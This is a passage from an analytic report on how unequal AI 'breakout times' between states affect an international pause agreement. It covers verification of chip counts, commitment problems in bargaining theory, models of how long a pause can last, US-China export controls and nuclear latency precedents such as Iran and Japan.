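Iraq's refusals before the 2003 war had worse consequences. The office that hid its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it could have exposed his security arrangements. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. Coe and Vaynman report that the 2002 intelligence judgement rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq's record of concealment seemed to explain the lack of direct evidence.

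The same inspections can therefore carry very different risks for two parties. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be riskier for a closed state whose military runs the relevant sites than for one with a free press and civilian owners. On that reasoning, China would risk more of its military and political secrets than the United States would. American companies would risk more of their technical secrets, because an inspector who learned their best training methods could shorten China's breakout time.

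Unequal chip counts also make disclosure riskier for the medium party than for the large one. If the medium party proved that it had only 100,000 chips, the large party would learn that its rival needed 289 days to complete the forbidden run, and the medium party would lose any protection it had gained from seeming stronger. If the large party proved that it had 800,000, it would confirm the medium party's fears but become no easier to defeat.

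### Which declarations would help most?

A verified chip count is the natural place to start. In the example of A and B, it would remove the fear of 100,000 hidden chips. The shortest credible breakout time would rise from 72 days to 145, and the feared margin would improve from minus 18 days to plus 55. The result would hardly change even if inspectors could trace only 98.5% of the chips. However, a chip count would not remove the doubt about secret methods.

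The next table applies the same two doubts to the three parties in the running example. Each party may have twice as many chips as it appears to have, and may need only half as many operations.

| Party | True breakout time | Shortest credible estimate | Estimate after a verified chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 36 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| Medium | 289 days | 72 days | 145 days |
| Small | 7.9 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

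If detection and response take 90 days, the count changes the outcome only for the medium party. Others could stop the small party in time even on the worst assumption, and they could not stop the large one in time even if they knew the truth.

A country's total compute may matter less to its breakout time than how many of its chips can work together. Published estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of about two, but its breakout time differs 45-fold depending on whether it uses only Huawei's Horinger site or pools all its chips except those in foreign clouds. Declaring the size of each site and the high-speed links between sites would narrow that range far more than a more accurate national total would. Such a declaration would reveal little about algorithms, but it would show a rival where the most important targets were.

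The most useful declaration for the large party is a continuous report of what its chips are doing. In the original example, detection and response took 90 days, 60 of them for detection. If monitoring equipment revealed a seizure or a forbidden run within a day, the total would fall to 31 days, and the response would be complete five days before the end of the 36-day breakout instead of 54 days after it. Better training methods could easily erase that five-day margin.

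*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such checks might work. Inspectors would confirm that operators had described their declared work accurately, that known data centres had no unexplained computing time, and that nobody had hidden sites. Chips could log their own activity, or separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips and measure the chips' power use. Secure computers would analyse the results without exposing the models or code.

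The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for revealing so little. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any place and time, then concluded that their own country could not accept them. The treaty instead used a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was forbidden, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector that would report only whether a state was complying.

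For AI, much of the verification equipment does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical checks until research has advanced substantially. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing further testing. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

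## What happens when the margins shift over time?

Two governments could know each other's breakout times exactly and still fail to agree, because those times will change. Chip factories expand, export rules change and stocks of chips grow, so an agreement that gives both sides enough time to respond today may not do so in two years. A party that expects its position to worsen may prefer to act while it is still strong. This is a commitment problem, in which the party that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise to hold back later.

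### A bargain that nobody can keep

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose a leader and a follower share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. Either can force a confrontation, which destroys a fifth of the benefits and gives the rest to the winner. Today the leader would have a 70% chance of winning. A confrontation is therefore worth 56 a year to the leader (0.7 × 80) and 24 a year to the follower (0.3 × 80). Over ten years, the leader's share comes to 560. Both would do better with a permanent division of 65 to 35.

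Suppose the follower's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70% in the second year and stay there. It could then get 56 a year by force and would accept nothing less, so the leader could get at most 44. Even if the follower gives up its whole share in the first year, the leader gets only 100 + 9 × 44 = 496, which is less than it would get by forcing a confrontation now. The follower would promise to keep to the 65–35 split, but both sides know that it would gain by breaking the promise.

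If the follower's chance rose only to 50%, the leader could get up to 640 from peace and would wait. It would also wait if the chance rose to 70% in yearly steps of ten points. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the parties save by not fighting. If the parties care enough about a long future, this becomes

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

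where Δ is the shift in the probability of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. When fighting destroys a fifth, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

In Fearon's account, a shift in power can lead two states to war even when they agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives and act in good faith. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. In 1914, German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russian power was growing. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk it.

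### Fear of catch-up and fear of being locked behind

The example describes a leader who fears that a rival will catch up. For AI, the confrontation could be an all-out race, an attack on data centres, or a refusal to sign an agreement in the first place. If American officials expected Chinese chip factories to erase America's advantage, they might prefer to use it now.

A follower may have the opposite fear. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning today but will have only 5% once the leader has much more capable AI. A confrontation now is worth 240 to it over the ten years. If it waits, the leader will be able to take 76 a year by force. If the leader then leaves it the remaining 24, the follower would get up to 316 in total and would rather wait. If the leader leaves it only the 4 a year it could expect from a fight, it would get at most 136 and would rather act now. Whether the follower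 waits therefore depends on how much more than 4 a year the leader will leave it once the leader is stronger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems of this kind create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Both fears could exist at once, with American officials worried about Chinese factories and Chinese officials worried about American models.

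Expecting to deal with each other for decades may do little to keep either government to its promises. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a duel. Repeating the encounter does not help, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot punish it. The same would be true of a breakout that gave one country lasting control. If a breakout gave only a temporary lead, the threat of later punishment could still deter it.

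### A clock that runs while everyone complies

Margins can shrink even when nobody cheats and neither side's AI improves. In Gan's main example, both countries honour a 36-month pause, but their compute doubles every six months and their research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret programme in month 12 is as far behind as it was when the pause began, but its own research goes twice as fast. It learns from the leader no faster than before, so its catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61.

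| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, and by month 24 the agreement is worth less than that. Its value falls below that of a race at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the critical window of 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that date, but neither country would accept the burden of the inspections required.

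A detection standard that works at the start of the pause can fail later. Suppose inspectors must discover any breakout within a year. If the follower starts a breakout in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Gan contrasts this case with Powell's theory, in which power itself shifts. In Gan's case, the visible gap in capability stays the same while the capacity for a quick breakout grows with the stock of chips. A government that compared only the two countries' models would see no change over two years, even though its time to respond had fallen by more than half.

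A declining state in Powell's theory acts early because it foresees its decline, whereas a country in Gan's model leaves only once the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Gan analyses each review date separately, so no country in the model breaks out in month 10 because of what will happen in month 19. Real governments might, so the agreement could fail before month 18.9.

### How much the date depends on the assumptions

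The date moves a long way when Gan's illustrative inputs change.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| A response takes one month | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
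| The leader would win 55% | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The even split of control is especially doubtful, because a leader with several times as much compute would probably expect more than half. If it gets 60%, the agreement lasts less than three months. A larger lead would also lengthen the follower's catch-up time, which would help the agreement last, but Gan does not link the two.

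The main example also fixes the leader's window at 12 months, although the leader's compute is growing too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, its window shrinks faster than the follower's and the date comes earlier, at month 12.4. The general pace of AI development hardly affects the date. Doubling the length of full-speed development from 18 months to 36 moves it only to month 19.1.

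Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, though it does not slow a breakout. Both countries will therefore pay for more monitoring. The agreement lasts about two months longer for each percentage point by which the research lowers the risk of catastrophe under it. This extension disappears if verifying the research raises monitoring costs by more than 27%.

With the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the danger, the agreement works only from month 6.1, when the threat to restart becomes credible, until month 10.4. These dates are not forecasts. The more reliable finding is that catch-up time keeps falling as long as compute keeps growing.

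### What could move the American and Chinese margins?

Rhodium Group projects the ratio of American compute to the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent, under two American policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, Washington enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

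| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

An American government might want to act early if it expected its lead to shrink to three to one, and a Chinese government might want to do the same if it expected that lead to grow to 17 to one. The same change in export policy could therefore calm one side and alarm the other.

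Gan's results for stronger followers roughly indicate how long an agreement could last at these ratios if China stays six months behind in capability. If the follower had about 7% of the leader's compute (slightly more than at 17 to one), the agreement would last until month 8. With about 18% (close to five to one), it would last only until month 2.5. At three to one, the window would be near the 6.89-month minimum from the first day, so an agreement signed in 2030 might never be worthwhile.

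The evidence on Chinese production is mixed. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next AI processor in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, but a launch date does not show how many chips the company can make. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei ships its own without naming the source. The source matters in a long breakout because Huawei could then rely only on Chinese memory.

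China's ambitions suggest rapid growth in data centre capacity. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a draft plan for data centres that would use 80% domestic chips, with a target date of 2028, but warns that limited chip production could delay it.

Changes to export rules can shift the margins faster than new factories can. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a loosening in January 2026, when American officials began reviewing exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Ten months later, BIS (2026), the American export control agency, tightened policy by announcing a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

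According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad may now depend on those licences. After two reversals in a year, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise to keep export policy unchanged throughout a pause.

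Chips can also become harder to trace. In May 2026, American officials issued guidance on the licences that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need. Quartz (2026) reports that officials were concerned that subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia might have obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. Stricter enforcement can stop new purchases, but it does not help inspectors find chips that were already bought.

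Tighter controls might therefore both help and hurt. They would leave China with fewer chips, but if buyers turned to smugglers, a larger share of those chips would be hard for inspectors to find. In Gan's main example, a rise of about 74% in the cost of monitoring would prevent the agreement from starting.

### Slower chip growth

If compute stopped growing, Gan's clock would stop too, because a follower that broke out later would be no faster than one that broke out at once. A complete freeze may be unnecessary. For two countries with equal compute and capability, Gan gives the response window in month t of the pause as

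window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γL) − 1) × e^(−γt)].

Here L is the starting window, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute. The next table gives the formula's results for L = 12 months and the same critical window of 6.89.

| Compute doubles every | The agreement lasts until about |
|---|---|
| 6 months | month 12 |
| 12 months | month 22 |
| 24 months | month 41 |
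| 36 months | month 60 |

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. On these assumptions, the agreement would last that long only if compute doubled no more than about once every three years. The hundredfold growth that Forethought describes between 2033 and 2040 means doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, the agreement would last about two years, unless monitoring became much cheaper or each side could disable the other's additional chips in time.

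A freeze would have to cover factories as well as chips, or a country could expand its production lines and then leave the agreement. It would also preserve the existing ratio of chips between countries, which a follower may find hard to accept. Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, since this may prevent an attack. In classical balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. Chips would be poor compensation, because letting both sides add them would shorten both breakout times.

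### Reviews and moving caps

Regular reviews would let the parties strengthen inspections as the window shrinks. In Gan's main example, monitoring in month 18 must be 69% more intensive than at the start. The parties could also use the reviews to end the pause earlier if they were no longer willing to pay for the stronger inspections.

The parties could also change caps in small steps. Powell discusses bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military power, as chips would be under an AI agreement. A single concession can lead to war if it changes the balance of power sharply, as when a state gives up a mountain pass, but a series of small concessions need not, because each changes the balance only slightly. By this reasoning, raising a follower's cap a little every few months would be safer than tripling it after five years.

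Alternatively, the treaty could contain a formula that adjusts its terms automatically. If a party's chip factories expanded, the formula might require it to move more of its chips to inspected sites. If algorithms improved, the ceiling on training runs might fall. A party that had grown stronger would then have less opportunity to demand better terms at each review. But a rule tied to algorithms would be hard to apply, since a rival may not publish its best ones. A party that had become strong enough could also still leave the treaty, so the adjustments would have to be made before the shift became large.

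### End dates and notice

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions under which AI development could safely go further. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The right to let it lapse would favour whoever had the shorter breakout time by then, since that party would have less to fear from a race and could hold out for better terms.

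Gan's main example suggests a much shorter pause. A scheduled restart protects the leader if it comes before the follower could catch up. In a 36-month pause, this protection doesn't begin until month 31.8, almost 13 months after the parties stop finding monitoring worthwhile. In a pause of just under 26 months, it would begin as soon as the affordable monitoring ran out, leaving no dangerous interval.

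The end date helps only if the leader would restart on that day. If both sides expect a renewal, the follower has more time than the treaty suggests. Finke warns that if they don't expect one, developers may spend the final months preparing for a rapid expansion.

Notice periods in earlier treaties varied widely:

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| New START, on nuclear weapons | 3 months |
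| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| START, on nuclear weapons | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, on climate | 12 months, after an initial three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months |

Finke's recommended notice period of four months would match the construction time of the fastest frontier data centre so far. The shortest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt of power is 12 months, so a country that started one on the day it gave notice would need another eight months after leaving to finish it. Finke cautions that construction may get faster, so the notice period would need review.

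Construction times are a poor guide for a country whose chips are already running. In the earlier example, the large party could complete the forbidden run in 36 days. If others needed 30 days to respond to an open breakout, they would have six days to spare without a notice period and about 126 with one, provided the party obeyed the caps until the notice expired. Inspectors would have to stay until then to check that it did.

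Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. That might discourage a government from joining if it expected its position to weaken, since it would want to be able to leave before it became too weak. A general right to leave would reassure that government, but it would also let a rival leave once it had grown stronger. The treaty could instead allow withdrawal only after specified events, such as a non-member acquiring more than a stated number of chips.

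## What does the nuclear record show about unequal latency?

Governments have lived with very unequal nuclear breakout times for more than half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Some of these countries could probably build a bomb within a year or so, while others would need decades.

Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without a nuclear bomb to build one fairly quickly. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define it as having a working plant that either enriches uranium or separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two ways of making the material for a bomb. They count 32 countries that have had such a plant, while only ten have obtained weapons. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with suggesting in the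 1970s that analysts ask how long a country would need to get a bomb, not just whether it has one.

### Calculating a nuclear breakout time

About 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In weapon-grade uranium the share is about 90%. Centrifuges raise it by spinning uranium gas, which separates into an enriched product and depleted waste. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If F kilograms of feed at enrichment f yield P kilograms of product at enrichment p and W kilograms of waste at enrichment w, the effort is

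P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

The breakout time follows from a division like the one for a training run, with centrifuges in place of chips:

breakout time = SWU needed ÷ (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that publishes regular estimates for Iran, assumes that one weapon takes 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The table applies the formula to 5,060 of Iran's older centrifuges, each providing roughly one SWU a year.

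| Starting material | Waste left at | Uranium needed | SWU needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,460 kg | 4,820 | 348 days |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 0.3% | 665 kg | 1,730 | 124 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 44 kg | 56 | 4 days |

A country that starts with uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, has already done almost two thirds of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. At 60%, it has done about 99%. Breakout with the same centrifuges can therefore take a year or a few days, depending on how enriched the starting uranium is. Similarly, a stored AI model can shorten a breakout with the same chips.

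These times cover only making the material. The country must still turn it into a weapon and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft, though Fuhrmann reports wide agreement that making the material is by far the hardest step.

### Why Japan's latency alarms few governments

Japan has a large nuclear energy industry and had more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory at the end of 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Japan has enough for about a thousand bombs. Germany hosts a commercial enrichment plant, and Brazil enriches uranium for its reactors. All three belong to the same treaty as dozens of countries that have never run even a research reactor.

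The treaty never tried to equalize these margins. Several other things seem to have kept the arrangement stable. Fuhrmann considers American alliances a major reason why West Germany, Japan and South Korea did not build weapons. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb and would risk that protection by building one. Inspectors also watch the plants. At the end of 2012, about half of all enrichment and reprocessing plants ever built were under international safeguards. Some latent states, such as the Netherlands, have never shown serious interest in a weapon.

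Near-equal latency alone does not seem to explain why Brazil and Argentina, rivals with similar nuclear ambitions, never built a bomb. They remained suspicious of each other while their latency was nearly equal, and their programmes stopped causing alarm only after relations improved and the two countries set up a joint inspectorate in 1991.

The slow countries can also rely on stronger states to respond to a breakout, rather than on their own ability to race. If Japan broke out, its neighbours with no enrichment plant could do little by starting to build one. They would turn to the United States, China and other powers that already have weapons, influence over Japan's trade, or both. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the injured party has to make the threat to restart development itself.

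The record on secrecy is less reassuring. An earlier dataset that Fuhrmann compiled with a colleague lists 31 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2012. Of these, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and 22 built plants partly or wholly for military purposes. Much of this happened outside the treaty or before it existed, but it shows that many latent states wanted more than civilian nuclear power.

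### Iran's year of warning

Iran had the technology but not the alliances or the trust. Before the 2015 deal, American officials estimated that it could make enough material for one weapon in two or three months. The formula gives a similar answer of about 63 days for 1,730 SWU, since Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges operating and plenty of low-enriched uranium.

The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its older centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years it would not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. Starting from natural uranium, a breakout with those centrifuges would have taken 348 days. Using the permitted stock would have cut this to about 280 days, but a breakout would have been slowed because each centrifuge usually performed below one separative work unit (SWU) a year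 and Iran would have needed time to rearrange them. The agreement limited both centrifuges and uranium because either limit alone would have allowed a faster breakout.

Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily, so the other parties would have had most of the year to respond. The agreement still failed within three years. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. The long breakout time had protected the other parties against a sudden Iranian dash for a weapon, but it gave them no reason to stay if they disliked the rest of the agreement.

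Iran was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. That November, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) concluded that Iran had enough uranium enriched to near 20% and 60% for a weapon. By September 2023, the institute put the breakout time at 12 days, according to Bernard's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). The estimate had fallen even though Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock.

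Better centrifuges accounted for about half of the fall in Iran's breakout time, and the uranium stock accounted for nearly all the rest. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that with only natural uranium to start from, Iran would have needed about five and a half months for one weapon, roughly half the year that the deal had provided. Iran was then offering to stop adding to its 60% uranium, but the institute pointed out that this would not lengthen the breakout time. A cap at the existing level would have left Iran with everything it needed for a quick breakout.

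Iran kept enriching uranium. Fortune (2025) reported an IAEA estimate that its stockpile enriched to 60% had reached 408.6 kilograms by mid-May 2025, almost 50% more than in February.

### After the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. They destroyed one of its three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment. Nuclear facilities were struck again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

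The attacks removed much of Iran's known capacity, but they also ended most outside knowledge of it. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that this figure dates from 13 June 2025, the day the first bombing began. The agency cannot establish how much remains, in what form, or where. At 44 kilograms per weapon, that stock would be enough for ten weapons, which matches the estimate in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

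The centrifuges are just as uncertain. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026, when the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

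Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its breakout time confidently. If it has the uranium and 200 hidden advanced centrifuges, each producing about five SWU a year, it could make the material for one weapon in about 20 days. If it has no working centrifuges, it must first build and install some, which could take far longer. Before June 2025 the breakout time was short, but inspectors could watch the declared plants. Now it may be longer, but a breakout could go unseen for weeks, so other countries may have no more time to respond than before.

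The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* (2026) reports that Western officials consider the risk of a covert weapons effort higher than before the first strikes. This report is second-hand and does not estimate the probability of such an effort, but it is consistent with the loss of access. American intelligence analysts expected the strikes of July 2026 to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

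Diplomacy has concentrated on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran at least to dilute it, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), and Iran's security chief was still refusing to send it abroad. Diluting it in Iran would lengthen the breakout time, but only if inspectors could confirm that Iran had diluted all of it.

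### Does latency deter an attack?

Iranian leaders had hoped that latency would protect them. Fuhrmann quotes former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as saying that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". North Korean officials made a similar claim in the early 2000s, before their first nuclear test. They handed a jar of plutonium metal to an American scientist in a visiting delegation and told the group that it had now seen their deterrent.

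Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways in which nuclear latency could deter an attack. A latent state may threaten to build a bomb if provoked, it may threaten to build one and then use it, or its rivals may be unsure whether it already has one. Each risks provoking the attack it is supposed to prevent.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann's earlier dataset covers 241 plants. To test whether latency deters military disputes, he and his colleague took pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, treated one country in each pair as the possible attacker, and compared targets with and without a working plant. Latent states, those with a working plant, were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute. They were also 77% more likely to start one, but that result disappeared once the analysis controlled for active weapons programmes.

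The two researchers called their findings far from definitive. Their test also counts a country with one small laboratory plant the same as one with an industry like Japan's, so it can suggest that having some latency helps, but not that being three months from a bomb deters better than being three years away.

Fuhrmann's book uses a larger set of about 250 sites in 33 countries and considers what a latent state appears to want. One test follows pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010 and measures how similarly they vote at the United Nations before and after one of them acquires a plant. It compares these pairs with similar ones in which neither state acquired a plant. When the new latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12% closer over at least six years. When the new latent state was racing for a bomb, their positions moved 10 to 32% further apart.

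United Nations votes measure security only indirectly, but Fuhrmann finds the same pattern in other measures. Restrained latent states face fewer international crises, and those allied to the United States eventually receive more American troops. States that race for a bomb provoke arms races and run a significant risk of preventive attack. He admits that restraint is hard to code, because governments often disagree about whether a programme is restrained, and officials within one government may too.

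*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It compares a range of military and bargaining outcomes and finds that latency invites coercion without producing deterrence. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully because they use different outcomes and measures. Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained and unrestrained programmes removes some of the conflict, since an average over both could easily hide benefits for the first group and harms for the second.

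Latency may be more useful for bargaining than for defence. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants received more cooperative approaches from the United States. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), which New Books Network summarizes, explains why more capacity does not always bring more leverage. To win concessions, a state must be able to threaten to build a bomb and also promise convincingly not to. The threat is weak if the state is years away from a bomb, and the promise is hard to believe if it is only days away. Volpe argues that the best bargaining position is around the point where a state can make the material for a bomb, and tests the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

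Volpe's argument implies that if one party to an AI agreement could break out in weeks and another would need years, the fast party would find it hard to reassure anyone and the slow one would have little to bargain with. The fast party might even benefit from a longer breakout time, if others then believed its promises.

### Iraq after 1981

In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France was building for Iraq, because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. The attack succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq lost the reactor and never completed a bomb.

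The raid on the Osirak reactor also seems to have made Iraq try harder to build a nuclear weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that Iraq had no fully committed weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards Iraq began a much larger secret effort based on enriching uranium. Fuhrmann likewise describes Iraq as trying very hard to build a weapon between 1981 and 1991. The 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended the effort.

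The raid may still have bought time, since nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 had no comparable sequel that outsiders have found. But in Iraq the attack removed a visible route to the bomb, and the government replaced it with several that outsiders could not see. Iran's loss of inspectors since 2025 carries the same danger. (Attacks on AI data centres raise related questions, with different targets and warning times.)

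### A world of states able to rearm

The closest nuclear parallel to an AI pause is a hypothetical world in which the nuclear powers have given up their weapons but still know how to make them. Everyone would then be latent, and some could rearm sooner than others.

Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that a world without nuclear weapons could still deter aggression, because an attacker would know that its victim could rebuild its arsenal and retaliate weeks later. Schell would have let countries maintain an agreed level of readiness to rearm, so the treaty would have regulated breakout times. Michael Mazarr proposed a less drastic version in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). Governments would give up assembled, ready weapons but keep the means to put some back together.

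In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling thought a disarmed world would be unstable and called it a "nervous world". He predicted that a dozen or so countries would have plans to rearm at a moment's notice and lists of rival nuclear facilities to destroy first. Any crisis could start a race to rearm, and whoever finished first could coerce or attack the others.

A simple calculation shows what unequal rearmament times would add. Suppose A needs 30 days to rearm and B needs 90, and B discovers A's effort on day 10. A is armed on day 30 and B on day 100, so A has a monopoly for 70 days. In general,

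length of monopoly = B's rearmament time + detection time − A's rearmament time.

If both need 30 days, the monopoly shrinks to 10 days, the time B takes to notice. Schell's agreed readiness would therefore help a great deal, but even equal breakout times would not remove the advantage of starting first.

The disagreement is then about what A could do with its monopoly. If B's facilities are numerous and well protected, they may survive until B has rearmed, and the prospect of later retaliation may deter A from starting. If A could destroy them with its first few weapons, B's ability to rearm on day 100 would be useless. Schelling argued in the 1960s that disarmament would last only if falling somewhat behind in a renewed race were not too damaging, but by 2009 he doubted that anyone could arrange this.

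Kenneth Waltz, who believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace, argued in *Thoughts about Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997) that dismantling them would replace a reliable deterrent with a scramble to rebuild during a crisis. Unequal rebuilding times would make that scramble worse. If a country needs 90 days to rearm and its rival needs 30, the slower country has to start before it has clear evidence of a threat, and its rival may then take this as proof of bad intentions.

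In *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), Charles Glaser instead objected that relations good enough to make disarmament safe would also make the existing arsenals much less dangerous, so disarmament would add little. Applied to rearmament times, his argument suggests that wide differences are tolerable between countries with little reason to fight, as between Japan and most of its fellow treaty members. It also suggests that equal times would give only modest protection to countries that do have reason to fight.

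Fuhrmann is somewhat closer to Schell. He thinks his findings give some reason to expect that latent powers could still deter one another in a disarmed world. But he makes an exception for sudden invasions, such as the American conquest of Iraq in 2003. Against such an attack, latency helps only a country within days of a bomb, because a slower country's government would fall before the bomb was finished.

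### Where AI differs

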